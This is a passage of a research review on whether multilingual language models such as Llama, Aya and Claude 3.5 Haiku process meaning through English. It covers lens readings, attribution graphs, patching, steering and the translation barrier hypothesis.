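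Harrasse and colleagues go further and call the shared space a fundamental property of the architecture. The 4-layer model is a problem for this claim, because its layers all had similar scores. The researchers suggest that the pattern appears only once a model reaches a certain size. But the 4-layer models were also trained on different text, so the comparison doesn't show whether size, depth or training data explains the difference. Llama-3.2-1B showed the rise and fall, but its score jumped again in the last layer, possibly because of how the transcoder was trained.

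A feature that responds to digits could score close to 1 without representing a meaning that the languages share. In the earliest layers, some features that mainly detect one token also respond to unrelated tokens in other languages, which raises their score in the broader sample. Harrasse and colleagues therefore use the 100 strongest activations for their main results. Because of the weighting, a few language-specific features that are active on most tokens can also lower the average for a whole late layer.

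### Attribution graphs across the mixtures

Attribution graphs help check the averages because they show which features contributed to a particular prediction. When the models had to complete a sentence about winter, spring, summer and autumn with the word for "seasons", the middle of the graph contained clusters of multilingual features, while the features at the beginning and end were mostly language-specific. Lists of weekdays and questions about opposites produced similar graphs.

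Function words were an exception. The models relied mainly on language-specific features to predict the preposition that follows "It was a piece" in English or "J'ai bu une tasse" ("I drank a cup") in French. Brinkmann and colleagues found shared features for grammatical properties such as number and tense, but a model that shares a feature for plurals between languages can still need separate features to choose between "of" and "de".

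Harrasse and colleagues also gave Llama-3.2-1B prompts much like the "fleur" example, in which "English: Flower" was followed by a label for French or Arabic. The graphs again had language-specific features at the beginning, language-neutral ones in the middle and features for the output language at the end. FLOWER therefore seems to follow roughly the same path as LARGE, although the model, task and languages differ.

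### Late features for the output language

In the 12-layer models, the features that most directly selected the output language were in the last layers. Each language had a few features that were active on 50 to 100 per cent of its tokens. Their strength could be calculated linearly from the tokens and from features in the early layers, so information about the language seems to travel alongside the shared meaning. This would explain how Kim and Lee's probes could identify a text's language at almost every layer, even though many middle-layer features are multilingual.

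Harrasse and colleagues tested these late language features by setting one language's features to zero and adding another's, with strengths taken from a translated prompt. The correct word in the new language rose substantially in the ranking, but moving it to first place usually required changing other features or searching for the right strength. This suggests that late language features affect the choice of language but don't control it alone.

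In Haiku, by contrast, swapping features in the first few layers was enough to change the output language. Those features responded to cues such as a French quotation mark. Harrasse and colleagues found similar early features on some prompts with quotation marks, but not consistently elsewhere. One explanation is that a model detects the output language early when there is a clear cue, and later features turn that information into a choice of words. This might also help explain why patching experiments give different results for when the output language is set, since a patch could transfer either the early information or the later choice.

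Languages that dominated the training data had fewer of these frequently active features, which Harrasse and colleagues take as further evidence that English is a default that needs less explicit support. They also found that the share of each language's own features that overlapped with those of English rose from about 77 per cent in the model trained on 20 per cent English to 84 per cent in the one trained on 90 per cent. This rise is weak evidence that the languages converge on English, because the numbers are hard to reconcile with the paper's definition. A feature belongs to a language only if at least half of the sequences that activate it are in that language, so it could belong to two languages only if those sequences were split exactly in half between them.

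### Attention, errors and unclear graphs

The largest gap in the original graphs is that they show what information an attention head moved, but not why it attended to that position. For example, the graph for the French prompt has edges from SMALL to LARGE, but the features for "opposite" influence this step by changing where heads attend. The graph holds attention fixed, so it can't show that influence, even though the task is to find the opposite. The evidence that these features matter comes from the swap experiment.

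Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, extended the method to cover this step. Before softmax, an attention score is the dot product of a query vector and a key vector. If each is a sum of features, the score is a sum over pairs of features:

> (q₁ + q₂) · (k₁ + k₂) = q₁·k₁ + q₁·k₂ + q₂·k₁ + q₂·k₂

Researchers can then rank the pairs to see which ones made the head attend to a position. They also calculate how much each head contributes to an edge in the graph.

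On the French prompt, a limited group of heads carried the edges from SMALL to LARGE. Features for "opposite" at the last position contributed to these heads' attention scores, as did features for adjectives at the position being read. When Kamath and colleagues suppressed the "opposite" features, "grand" became much less likely, and the model began to predict "petit" itself and similar words such as "faible" ("weak"). Suppressing the adjective features had a similar but smaller effect. These results support the researchers' earlier guess that certain heads reverse a word's meaning and that the "opposite" features help direct them.

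The extension has its own drawbacks. A head's attention to one position also depends on the scores at the others, so a high score at one position may matter less than a low score at another, and researchers still have to look for such cases by hand. Kamath and colleagues also used sparse autoencoders on the residual stream instead of cross-layer transcoders. As a result, the edges that pass through MLPs are no longer linear and may apply only to the prompt being studied.

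Error nodes are another obstacle. They send input to other nodes but have no incoming edges, so a path can't be traced back past them. Ameisen and colleagues gave Haiku a request, written in scrambled letters, for malicious software. Almost all the nodes on the scrambled words were error nodes, and the graph could not show how the model had recognised the request as harmful. A language that is rare in the transcoder's training data might cause similar gaps.

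Building the transcoders also takes a lot of computation. Ameisen and colleagues estimate that a cross-layer transcoder for the 9-billion-parameter version of Gemma 2 would take about 3,800 hours on an H100, a high-end AI chip. Other researchers can do less of this computation by using published sets of transcoders. Hanna and colleagues list sets for Gemma, Llama and Qwen models with up to 14 billion parameters. Lindsey, Nanda and McGrath describe replications and extensions by researchers from five organisations, including Google DeepMind and EleutherAI.

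Even with a good transcoder, many graphs are too incomplete or complicated to interpret. Lindsey and colleagues got satisfying insight from about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and their published examples come from that quarter. The swaps show that Haiku can use shared features to find an opposite in three languages, but not how often it does so. It may work differently on the prompts with unclear graphs.

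## Whether the model works in English or in a shared meaning space

Claude 3.5 Haiku finds opposites in French and Chinese with features it also uses in English, but those features often connect most strongly to English words. Researchers who agree on results like this still disagree about whether the model "thinks in English", partly because the phrase covers several claims. *LinguaMap* (2026), for example, describes a single "English-thinking" phenomenon, citing both the English words in Llama 2's middle layers and Haiku's stronger connections to English words. These findings support different claims, and one can be true of a model without the other.

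### Four claims about English

- *English pivot:* the model turns the input into English words, works with those words, and translates the result into the output language.
- *English-leaning concepts:* the languages share concepts, and the activations for those concepts lie nearer to English words than to words in other languages.
- *English default:* the languages share concepts, and the model expresses them in English unless something makes it choose another language.
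- *Separate languages:* each language has its own representation of FLOWER, and the model converts one into another directly.

An English lean and an English default are compatible, and Haiku shows signs of both. The claims make these predictions:

| Claim | Lens in the middle layers | Patching between languages | Training without English |
|---|---|---|---|
| English pivot | English words | works, and English donors do best | another language becomes the pivot, or none does |
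| English-leaning concepts | mostly English words | works with donors in any language | concepts still shared, with a different lean or none |
| English default | English words may appear until the output language takes effect | works with any donor, and weakening the language signal produces English | concepts still shared, with a different default |
| Separate languages | words in the input or output language | averaging donors over several languages fails | no change in the other languages |

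English words in the lens output are evidence against the claim that the model processes each language separately, but they fit the other three claims about equally well. Patching and changes to the training data are better ways to distinguish among those three.

### The argument from English tokens

The argument "English tokens appear in the middle layers, so the model thinks in English" depends on four premises:

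1. The lens ranks English tokens first in the middle layers, even when the prompt and the reply contain no English.
2. The language of the top-ranked token is the language of the activation.
3. Later layers use this English representation to produce the reply.
4. Using an English representation in this way amounts to thinking in English.

Wendler and colleagues' readings of Llama 2 support the first premise for single-word replies. In *Do Multilingual LLMs Think In English?*, Schut, Gal and Farquhar (2025) tested the premise on whole sentences. They had each of four models write 720 sentences and applied the lens to every word. GPT-4o then judged whether the decoded English words included a translation or close synonym of the word the model wrote.

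For Mandarin, they found an English equivalent for 71 per cent of words in Gemma-2-27B, 69 per cent in Mixtral-8x22B, 55 per cent in Llama-3.1-70B and 41 per cent in Aya-23-35B. Gemma's training focused on English, while Aya's covered 23 languages, so the training mixture probably explains part of the difference. The percentages may be a little high because GPT-4o could pick the best match from a list of decoded words. In one of its worked examples, "how" counts as a close synonym of the Dutch "waarop" ("on which").

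In both Llama and Aya, the lens often showed English equivalents for nouns and verbs but rarely for articles and prepositions. For example, when Llama continued a French sentence about a boat, the lens showed them for "eau" ("water"), "lac" ("lake") and "soleil" ("sun"), but not for "du" or "le".

If the model drafted an English sentence and then translated it, it should also produce the English function words. Their absence is evidence against a complete English draft, though the lens might have missed them. Shared concepts could simply explain the absence, because "lac" expresses a concept that English also has a word for, while the choice between "le" and "la" depends on French grammar.

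### Models with other dominant languages

The first premise fails for some models. Wu, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *The Semantic Hub Hypothesis*, estimated the language of lens readings without choosing a list of words in advance. They used web text to calculate how strongly each token t indicates each language ℓ, and combined this with the lens probabilities:

> P(ℓ) = Σₜ P(ℓ | t) · P_lens(t)

For example, if a token is twice as common in English text as in French text and occurs in no other language, it counts two-thirds towards English and one-third towards French.

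When Llama 2 and Llama 3 processed Chinese text, English dominated the middle layers and Chinese dominated only the last ones. In Baichuan-2, which was trained mostly on Chinese, Chinese dominated the middle layers on English text, and English dominated only the last ones. BLOOM, which was trained on a more balanced mix of languages, showed no clear dominant language, and its top tokens were often symbols without an obvious meaning.

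*Beyond English-Centric LLMs* (Zhong, Cheng and colleagues, 2024) compared three models with 13 billion parameters each. When translating from French to Japanese, Llama 2 showed English in its middle layers. Swallow, a version of Llama 2 with further training on mostly Japanese text, showed both English and Japanese. LLM-jp, trained on equal amounts of English and Japanese text, showed mainly Japanese.

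LLM-jp's readings also depended on the output language. On gap-filling prompts, Japanese was more prominent than English when the answer was in Chinese, and English was more prominent when the answer was in French. Similar characters probably don't explain the Japanese readings, because the researchers chose words written differently in Chinese and Japanese, such as 原则 and 原則 ("principle"). So a single model may not have one fixed latent language.

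*What Language(s) Does Aya-23 Think In?* found that several languages, including Japanese, appeared in layers 20 to 27 of the 8-billion-parameter Aya-23 as it translated from English to Chinese. English was the strongest. On the same task, Llama 3.1 showed mostly English, and a version of Llama 2 adapted to Chinese showed mostly Chinese. This example can't establish that either language serves as a pivot, because English was the input language and Chinese was the output language.

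The researchers compared the models on 54 translation tasks. Aya's readings differed significantly from Llama's for 8 of the 13 languages tested. Across the models, the output language affected the readings more than the input language did. The researchers regard these results as only partial support for the idea that Aya works in several languages, since English remained stronger than the others.

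### The semantic hub hypothesis

The semantic hub hypothesis offers an explanation for these differences. Wu and colleagues propose that a model maps different kinds of input into one space, where representations are easiest to read as words in the dominant language of its training data. The name comes from a neuroscience theory that a central "hub" in the brain connects information from areas specialised for functions such as sight and sound.

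The hypothesis has two parts. The first is that an activation should be more similar to one with the same meaning in another language than to one with a different meaning:

> sim(h_French(FLOWER), h_Chinese(FLOWER)) > sim(h_French(FLOWER), h_Chinese(MOUNTAIN))

The second is that the activation should be closer to the output row for the next word in the dominant language than to the row for its equivalent in the input language.

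Words can cluster by language and still share directions for concepts, so a model can meet the first condition without merging the languages. In the four-coordinate toy model, "fleur" is more similar to 花 than to 山, which satisfies the condition, but it is most similar to the French word "montagne".

Wu and colleagues tested this condition on 5,260 pairs of English and Chinese sentences. In Llama 2, Llama 3, Baichuan-2 and BLOOM, translations had more similar representations than unrelated sentences did, most clearly in the middle layers. BLOOM therefore seems to share representations between languages even though it has no dominant language to label them.

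The researchers also tested inputs other than ordinary text. Sums written in numerals produced activations similar to those for the same sums in English words. Even when the sums used different numbers, such as "5+3" and "two plus six", their activations were more alike if the sums had the same value. At commas in Python lists, Llama 2's middle layers gave "and" a higher probability than the token that came next. In LLaVA, a model that processes images as well as text, the word for an image patch's colour was the top token up to about 20 per cent of the time.

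These examples cast doubt on the premise that the top token reveals the activation's language. An image has no language, and LLaVA's vocabulary contains no image tokens, so the lens can only map the activation for a red patch to text tokens. "Red" may be the nearest available label for the concept RED. An advocate of the English pivot could reply that the model also converts images into English, and the lens readings alone can't rule that out.

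Some tokens also rank highly regardless of the content. Wu and colleagues looked for words for a person's role in an event, such as "agent" for whoever acts and "recipient" for whoever receives something. Llama 3 gave "agent" the highest probability for almost every role. The correct role came first only after they subtracted each word's average probability. Applying the same correction to translated words would show how much of English's lead comes from a general preference for English tokens.

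### Two ways to measure an activation's language

*Lingua Franca or Probing Artifact?* compared the lens with a method that ignores the output vocabulary. For each layer, the researchers fitted a Gaussian mixture model, which represents the activations from each language's texts as a cloud with a centre and a spread. If the clouds have equal weight, the probability that a new activation h belongs to language ℓ is

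> P(ℓ | h) = density of cloud ℓ at h / sum of all clouds' densities at h

If the French cloud had a density of 0.3 at the activation h, the English cloud 0.1 and the others zero, h would have a 75 per cent probability of being French. The lens could still rank an English word first, because it compares h with token directions instead of with activations from other texts.

The researchers applied the logit lens and the mixture model to questions in ten languages other than English. The lens gave English much more probability than the mixture model did, especially between 50 and 75 per cent of the way through the layers. In Llama 3.1, the mixture model already favoured the question's language at a depth where the lens still showed a strong English signal.

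The model's activations for a French question mostly didn't resemble those from English text, which is evidence against the model having completely converted the question into English. But a residual stream can keep information about the French input alongside an English word. The mixture model's results also differed between language models. It temporarily favoured English in Aya-23, but kept the languages separate through almost all of OLMo-2.

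The best evidence that models represent languages separately comes from measuring how their activations group by language. *Where Are Language-Specific Features Represented in Multilingual LLMs?* (Martins and Dunn, 2026) compared Llama 3.2 1B's activations for 400,000 sentences in Spanish, Portuguese and French. In early, middle and late layers, at least 98 per cent of the sentences were closest to the average for their own language. A classifier that identified a sentence's language from about 200 options scored between 0.88 and 0.91 at every layer, where 1 is perfect.

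Martins and Dunn also used sentences that are valid in both Spanish and Portuguese, such as "Este documento será publicado esta semana" ("This document will be published this week"). Adding a clearly Spanish or Portuguese sentence before an ambiguous one moved the ambiguous sentence's activations, so context can change which language the model represents even when the spelling stays the same. They conclude that the model favours Spanish for ambiguous sentences, but their distances seem unreliable for these short texts, since 97 per cent of the Portuguese examples were closest to French in the last layer.

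Their results show that this model's middle layers retain language information. As they acknowledge, those layers could still represent shared concepts, since a constant offset for each language would produce the same clusters.

*The Transfer Neurons Hypothesis* (2025) gives further evidence of incomplete sharing. In Llama 3 8B, activations from five languages moved closer together towards the middle layers, but Japanese and Korean stayed partly separate from the others. The model's representation of a concept may therefore have a large part that all languages share and a smaller part that only some do.

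### Romanized words before other scripts

The script of the output language can also affect lens readings. *RomanLens* (Saji, Husain and colleagues, 2025) studied models trained mainly on English as they produced words in non-Latin scripts. When the smallest Llama 2 translated the French "porte" ("door") into Hindi, the lens showed fragments of "darwaza", the Hindi word in Latin letters, before it showed Hindi characters. The researchers call this latent romanization.

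In the last ten layers of Gemma 2 9B, romanized tokens sometimes had a lens probability above 0.1 in Hindi, Gujarati, Tamil, Telugu, Malayalam and Georgian. This didn't happen in Chinese, so we wouldn't expect to see "hua" for 花. The rate was at most about 1 per cent in any layer at the first token of a word, and rose to as much as 20 per cent at the last token. English readings came earlier in the network, so romanization seems to be part of spelling out a word that has already been chosen.

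Saji and colleagues interpret the romanized forms as a bridge between concepts and other scripts. In one experiment, they patched concepts from Hindi prompts into prompts that called for Italian replies. The results were almost the same whether the Hindi was in its native script or in Latin letters. This shows that the model can extract the same concept from both scripts, but not that it has to romanize a word before writing it in Hindi script. Testing that would require suppressing the romanized form and checking whether the model could still write the word.

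*The Latin Substrate* changed models' activations to study what determines the script they write in. The researchers averaged the difference between activations for Latin-script and native-script versions of Hindi and Arabic sentences. Adding this average to the activations of Llama-3.1-8B also switched replies in Greek, Thai and other scripts to Latin letters. Subtracting it from activations for languages that use Latin letters had less predictable effects, sometimes moving Polish towards Cyrillic and Indonesian towards Thai script.

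Patching five late attention heads was enough to switch Hindi from Latin script to the native script. This worked 36 per cent of the time when the researchers patched only the first token, and every time when they patched all tokens. They found no small group of heads that switched the native script to Latin. Latin script therefore seems to be a default that specific components override, much as English is in Haiku.

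"Flower" and 花 differ in script as well as language, so a default to Latin script could explain some of English's advantage. It can't explain all of it, because Wendler and colleagues also saw English appear before French and German, which use the same alphabet.

### Steering with English words

The strongest case for an English pivot comes from interventions. Schut and colleagues used steering vectors, directions that they added to activations to make a model write about a topic. For a topic such as ANIMAL, the procedure is

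> v = average activation for sentences about animals − average for other sentences
>
> h′ = h + γv

where γ sets the strength. They tested 72 words with ten prompts each, and added another vector to encourage the right output language. A trial succeeded if the sentence included the target word and remained coherent. Vectors from English sentences generally worked best, even better than vectors from sentences in the output language.

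Vectors from some languages can work better than others even when the languages share a concept space, though Schut and colleagues argue that vectors from every language should work equally well if the space were universal. Suppose an English sentence activates the ANIMAL direction at a strength of 3 and a French sentence activates it at 2, because the model learned the concept mostly from English text. With γ at 5, the English vector adds 15 units and the French one adds 10. If it takes 12 units to change the topic, only the English vector succeeds, even though the direction isn't specific to English.

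Their measurements don't rule out this explanation. Vectors for the same topic pointed in similar directions across languages, with a cosine similarity of about 0.8. Llama-3.1-70B also splits the experiment's English words into fewer tokens, averaging 1.39 per word compared with about 2 in French, German and Dutch. A fairer test would match the vectors' effects within their own languages before comparing their effects across languages.

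English also doesn't have an advantage in every intervention. Wu and colleagues changed the sentiment of Llama 3's Spanish and Chinese text by adding the difference between its activations for "good" and "bad". The English words were about as effective as their Spanish or Chinese equivalents. Körner and colleagues found that for Chinese and Russian replies in EuroLLM, English donors did no better than an average of other languages.

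Wu and colleagues' experiments with sums and code support the third premise in a limited form. Given "4=1+", a model normally continues with "3". Adding the difference between the activations for two English number words made it write "2+1" instead, and the same kind of change worked in up to 90 per cent of sums. The "+1" is weaker evidence, because the model could correct the sum by reading the "2" it had just written.

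In Python, range(5) and range(0, 5) mean the same thing, but only the second states the starting number. Adding the direction for "start" and subtracting the one for "end" made Llama 2 choose the longer form in up to 67 per cent of cases. Later layers therefore use directions that can be identified from English words, even when the text is code. But as with the English nouns added to a vision-language model, the intervention may have worked by strengthening the concept START rather than the English word.

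The results of Schut and colleagues' own experiment with facts are consistent with shared concepts. They mixed activations from English and Dutch prompts about the capital of Canada. If each activation is the sum of a fact and a language, as in the averaging argument for BOOK, changing the proportions changes only the language part. As we would then expect, accuracy usually stayed between the levels for the two original languages. The models were most likely to answer in English, which supports an English default at least as well as an English pivot. Capitals are an easy case, though, because many have the same name in several languages.

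Part of Schut and colleagues' disagreement with Wendler and colleagues is about terms. Schut and colleagues call a space "English-centric" if its representations are closest to English. This includes both models that translate through English and models whose concepts lean toward English. Wendler and colleagues also describe Llama 2's concepts as closest to English words, but they don't conclude that the model translates into English.

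### Concepts that English doesn't separate

Researchers can test for an English pivot with words that English lacks. Chinese and Japanese have separate words for an older brother (哥哥 in Chinese, 兄 in Japanese) and a younger brother (弟弟 and 弟), while English usually uses "brother" for both. If a model translating from Japanese to Chinese passed on only the English word "brother", it would have no way to choose between 哥哥 and 弟弟. If it used shared concepts, it could keep the distinction even if the lens showed "brother" in both cases.

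A correct Chinese translation of 兄 (older brother) would rule out a pivot that passes on only the English word "brother", but not one that uses the phrase "older brother" or keeps extra information from the Japanese prompt. To distinguish these possibilities, researchers could patch the activation for 兄 into a prompt about 弟 (younger brother) and check whether the part of the activation that changes the Chinese reply also changes the lens reading. Schut and colleagues' word list includes both Chinese words for "brother", but they didn't run this test.

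Experiments on words with several meanings have mostly measured models' replies. *Benchmarking Concept-Spilling Across Languages in LLMs* (2026) describes work by Cahyawijaya and colleagues on words such as "Angel", which means "fishing rod" in German. Models often chose the meaning from the language with more training data. *Multilingual LLMs Struggle to Link Orthography and Semantics in Bilingual Word Processing* (2025) found a similar imbalance with words that have different meanings in two languages. A model resolved French, German and Spanish words in English sentences 70 per cent of the time, but English words only 34 per cent of the time.

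These errors show an English bias, but not necessarily an English pivot. The German word "Angel" is spelled like the English one, so the model might choose the wrong meaning before the middle layers. Errors with 兄 would be more informative, because it doesn't look like an English word.

English could also affect a concept's content. Zhong and colleagues asked models in Japanese when the school year starts in Japan (April). On a small set of such questions, they found that the middle layers first leaned towards answers from the culture of the latent language and later moved towards the right one. This is better evidence that English influences meaning than an English translation of "fleur" is. However, the lens might only have picked up a common answer that the later layers never used.

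*Cross-linguistic disagreement as a conflict of semantic alignment norms in multilingual AI* (2025) argues that a single representation shared by all languages would probably still reflect the large amount of English in the training data. For example, a model could use the same representation of BROTHER in every language but make the distinction between older and younger brothers less prominent than a Chinese speaker would.

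The fourth premise depends on what "thinking in English" means. If it means having concepts shaped by English text, many models probably do so to some extent. If it means forming English words or sentences and then translating them, English-leaning concepts are not enough to show that a model does this.

### What the evidence excludes

The evidence differs between models, so it doesn't support one answer for all of them.

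| Models | Claims the evidence counts against | Claims it supports or leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 and Llama 3 | completely separate languages, and in Llama 3.1 a full English draft | supports English-leaning concepts, leaves open an English step for nouns and verbs |
| Gemma-2-27B and Mixtral-8x22B | completely separate languages | leaves open an English pivot |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | completely separate languages | supports an English default |
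| Aya-23 | completely separate languages and a full English draft | supports shared concepts with a weaker English lean |
| EuroLLM | completely separate languages and a purely English format | supports shared concepts |
| Baichuan-2 and LLM-jp | English as the only latent language | supports a lean towards Chinese or Japanese |
| BLOOM and mGPT | a clear English lean in the readings | supports shared concepts in BLOOM |

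The strongest evidence against models processing each language completely separately comes from experiments that changed activations, such as Dumas and colleagues' averaging experiment and the Haiku feature swaps. The entries for Baichuan-2, LLM-jp and mGPT depend mainly on the lens, which could miss an English step. Harrasse and colleagues show most clearly that shared concepts don't require an English pivot, because their model trained without English still developed a shared middle stage. A model trained mostly on English might still learn to use such a pivot.

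Removing only what makes an activation English could test whether Llama 2 pivots through English or uses concepts that lean toward English. Researchers could look for a direction that distinguishes English words from their translations across many concepts, then remove it from the middle layers while the model translates from French to Chinese. They would need to check that the activation still represented FLOWER and, as a control, remove a similar direction for another language, such as German. If the model still produced 花, the translation would not depend on the English part of the representation. If it failed only when the English direction was removed, that would be much stronger evidence of a pivot than seeing "flower" in the lens.

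## What traces show when a reply fails or runs beyond one word

Most of the experiments so far test single-word replies that the model can usually produce. Users mostly want longer replies, and they most need a trace when a reply is wrong. Longer replies are harder to trace because a lens ranks candidates only for the next token, and each token the model writes changes the activations that follow. Failures are a good test of a trace, because an accurate one should help show which step went wrong.

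### Scoring words of several tokens

To score a word that has several tokens, a researcher can feed them to the model one at a time. Suppose a model splits the Estonian "lill" ("flower") into "li" and "ll". The researcher reads the lens probability of "li" after the prompt, adds "li" to the prompt, and then reads the probability of "ll". This procedure, called teacher forcing, works even for words that the model would not have written itself. Körner, Matveev and colleagues (2026), in *Copy First, Translate Later*, used it to compare a concept's translations in nine languages. At layer j, a word w with n tokens has the score

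> score(w) = (1/n) · Σₖ log Pⱼ(tₖ | prompt, t₁, …, tₖ₋₁)

Without the division by n, long words would score badly simply because they have more terms. But the division can overcorrect. If "li" has a probability of 0.1 and "ll" has a probability of 0.9 after "li", the whole word has a probability of 0.09. Averaging the logarithms gives the word the same score as a single token with a probability of 0.3, so it would score higher than "flower" at 0.2, although "flower" is more than twice as probable.

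Another option is to read every layer while the model writes its reply. In *The Translation Barrier Hypothesis*, Bafna, Li and colleagues (2025) recorded each layer's top token, added the final layer's token to the text, and repeated the process. Joining a layer's top tokens gives that layer's word. However, the text always continues from the final layer's token. If a middle layer's top token is "Bl", the start of the German "Blume", but the final layer's top token is "fle", the next reading follows "fle" and may never show "ume". The method may therefore miss words with several tokens and make languages with many single-token words, such as English, look more common.

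### Language labels for whole replies

*LinguaMap* applies the same idea to entire replies. For a reply of M tokens, each layer provides M top tokens, which the researchers join into words. A language-identification program estimates the probability that each word belongs to each language, and the researchers average these probabilities over the reply. They don't have to choose the expected words in advance or decide which language a fragment like "an" belongs to. But the average doesn't measure meaning, so a layer full of unrelated English words looks the same as one with an accurate English translation.

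Automatic language labels are also unreliable for short texts. Qian and Scherrer told Norwegian from Swedish by counting letters that only one of the two uses, such as "ø" in Norwegian and "ä" in Swedish. Bafna and colleagues discarded labels for languages outside their list, because intermediate layers often produce gibberish, which the labeling program would label more or less at random.

A reply can also start in the right language and switch later. In *Mechanistic Understanding and Mitigation of Language Confusion in English-Centric Large Language Models*, Nie, Schmid and Schütze (2025) took replies in which Llama 3 8B had switched and replaced the first token in the wrong language with one from a version of the model tuned on multilingual instructions. This raised the share of lines in the right language from 39.9 to 73.3 per cent, averaged over 15 languages. One token can evidently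 determine the language of much of what follows, so a trace of the reply's first word may miss the error.

Patching experiments suggest that language persists through a reply more easily than content does. Qian and Scherrer patched only one activation, at the end of the prompt, and 68 to 94 per cent of the translations came out in English. When both prompts asked for the same output language, patching at the layer where content first transferred improved the translations by only 1.8 points on a 100-point scale of overlap with a reference translation. Patching in an activation from an unrelated sentence lowered the score by 2.4 points. Language probably persists more easily because each English word in the reply makes the next more likely to be English, while the model has to return to the source sentence for the content of each new word.

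### Where a translation can fail

On the "fleur" prompt, a lens might show the following for three kinds of failure:

| Failure | Possible reply | Middle layers | Last layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model never recovers FLOWER | 山 ("mountain") | no word for FLOWER | 山 rises |
| It recovers FLOWER but can't express it in Chinese | 草 ("grass") | "flower" | Chinese words rise, but not 花 |
| It replies in the wrong language | flower | "flower" | "flower" stays first |

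Real errors can be harder to classify. When translating the German "irrtümlich" ("mistaken") into French, Körner and colleagues' model wrote "irréparable" instead of "erroné", apparently because it copied the first token, "irr", and then completed it as a French word. The reply is in the right language but has the wrong meaning, and we can't tell from it whether the model had recovered the correct meaning.

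### The translation barrier hypothesis

Under the translation barrier hypothesis, many poor replies come from the second kind of failure, in which the model finds the right concept but can't express it in the output language. To test this, Bafna and colleagues took 400 English words, split equally among nouns, verbs, adjectives and adverbs, and used Google Translate to list their translations and synonyms. Aya-23-8B and Llama 3.1 8B then translated the words from Spanish, Hindi and Telugu into 36 languages (108 language pairs).

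The researchers examined the last ten layers. They counted a concept as recovered if any layer before the final one produced a listed word for it in any language except the input language. The share of failures that they attribute to translation is

> share = (concepts recovered − correct replies) / wrong replies

For example, if a model recovers 80 concepts out of 100 but gives 30 correct replies, the share is (80 − 30) / 70, or 71 per cent.

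On average, translation accounted for 49.6 per cent of failures in Aya and 59.4 per cent in Llama. It accounted for more than half of the failures in 65 per cent of Aya's language pairs and 78 per cent of Llama's. The highest share in Llama was 91.1 per cent, for Spanish to Marathi.

The results for Telugu show that the method can also detect a failure to understand the input. Aya, which doesn't officially support Telugu, recovered 25 per cent of concepts from Telugu words, compared with 85 per cent from Spanish words. Translation accounted for 17.5 per cent of its failures with Telugu input. In a smaller test with four language pairs, the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 recovered about as many concepts as the 8-billion-parameter version but translated more of them correctly.

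Some features of the design probably inflate the translation share. A concept counts as recovered if the right word appears at any of nine layers in any of 35 languages, so some matches may be due to chance. A copied word can also count as recovered, since the Spanish "animal" is also an English word. And if the model gives a good Marathi translation that is missing from the list, the method records a translation failure. Missed multi-token words in the intermediate layers would lower the share.

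The two steps are also not fully independent, because the output language affects whether the model finds the concept as well as whether it finds the word. With Spanish input, Aya recovered concepts 33 percentage points more often when the output language was English than when it was Amharic.

Reading a word from a model's activations doesn't prove that the model had a usable concept. A researcher could use patching to test for one, by copying an activation from a failed Spanish–Marathi translation into a prompt that asks for French. If the model then wrote the right French word, the Spanish–Marathi prompt had produced a usable concept, and the failure came later.

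### Right answers in the wrong language

*LinguaMap* separates the ability to solve a task from the ability to reply in the right language. On multiple-choice questions in Spanish, Qwen-3-32B answered 76 per cent correctly, but only 0.3 per cent of its replies were in Spanish. On a reading-comprehension test, by contrast, 98 per cent of BLOOM-7.1B's replies were in the right language, but they scored only 4 out of 100 for overlap with the correct answers.

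Putting the instruction in English and leaving the question in another language made Qwen less likely to reply in the question's language. Across the five languages other than English, the share of replies in that language fell from 34 to 8 per cent, while accuracy rose from 47 to about 60 per cent. Some replies in a different language may be appropriate, because a user who writes an instruction in English may want an answer in English.

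The researchers placed the start of Qwen's language control at layer 55, where words in the expected language overtook English ones in the lens and the activations for translated prompts began to grow less similar. From layer 6 to layer 55, English prompts had average cosine similarities of about 0.99 with Spanish and French ones, 0.95 to 0.97 with Arabic and Japanese ones, and just under 0.9 with Hindi ones. In BLOOM, English words stayed below 10 per cent probability throughout, and the cosine similarity between English and Arabic prompts fell to 0.36 in the late layers.

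The lens readings are better evidence of language control than the cosines. To compute the cosines, *LinguaMap* averages raw activations over each prompt and has no baseline of unrelated prompts, so a cosine of 0.99 may not mean that the prompts share a meaning. The cosines also measure only the prompts, so they can't show when the model selects the language of its reply.

Nie and colleagues compared successful and failed replies. They applied the tuned lens to Llama 3 8B at the position just before the language switch and counted how many of the top ten tokens were English. English dominated the early and middle layers in both groups. In the last few layers, the expected language overtook English in successful replies but not in failed ones.

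They conclude that a failed transition in the last layers causes the confusion. But the final layer has to favour whatever token the model writes, so the two groups were bound to differ there. The groups could also differ earlier, in a part of the activation that the lens doesn't display as words. In the BOOK and LEMON experiment, patching revealed the choice of Italian well before the model had an Italian word ready. When Opus 4.6 replied to English prompts in Russian, written descriptions of its activations mentioned Russian long before the reply began.

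### Tuning the last layers

*LinguaMap* also tested whether retraining only the last layers would correct the language. The researchers used 2,500 business questions with reasoning and answers in the question's language. They retrained the last layer of BLOOM and the last two or three of Qwen (the paper gives both numbers), then tested the models on other subjects. These are Qwen's results for multiple-choice questions with English instructions:

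| Layers trained | Replies in the right language (%) | Correct answers (%) |
|---|---|---|
| none | 8 | 61 |
| all | 99.9 | 79 |
| last layers | 99.6 | 74 |
| random selection | 98 | 2 |

Training only the last layers changed 1.5 billion of the model's 32 billion parameters and corrected the language almost as well as training all of them. This shows that the method works, but it is weaker evidence about where language control normally happens, since late layers may be able to correct a mistake that began earlier. Training random layers also produced the right language 98 per cent of the time, although it ruined the answers. A better comparison would train an equally large block of neighbouring layers in the middle of the network and check that the model still worked.

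The researchers had frozen every layer before the ones they trained, so the same prompt had to produce the same activations in the middle layers before and after training. The similarity between translated prompts in those layers therefore could not change, but when the researchers found it unchanged, they took this as evidence that the training had left the shared meanings intact.

### Neurons that respond to one language

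Other researchers have looked for language control in individual neurons, the units inside an MLP. Tang, Luo and colleagues (2024), in *Language-Specific Neurons*, introduced a widely used method for finding neurons that respond mainly to one language. They ran text in up to seven languages through models including Llama 2 and recorded how often each neuron's value was above zero in each language. They then scaled each neuron's frequencies to add up to one and calculated their entropy. Harrasse and colleagues later did the same for sparse features, but also divided the entropy by the logarithm of the number of languages.

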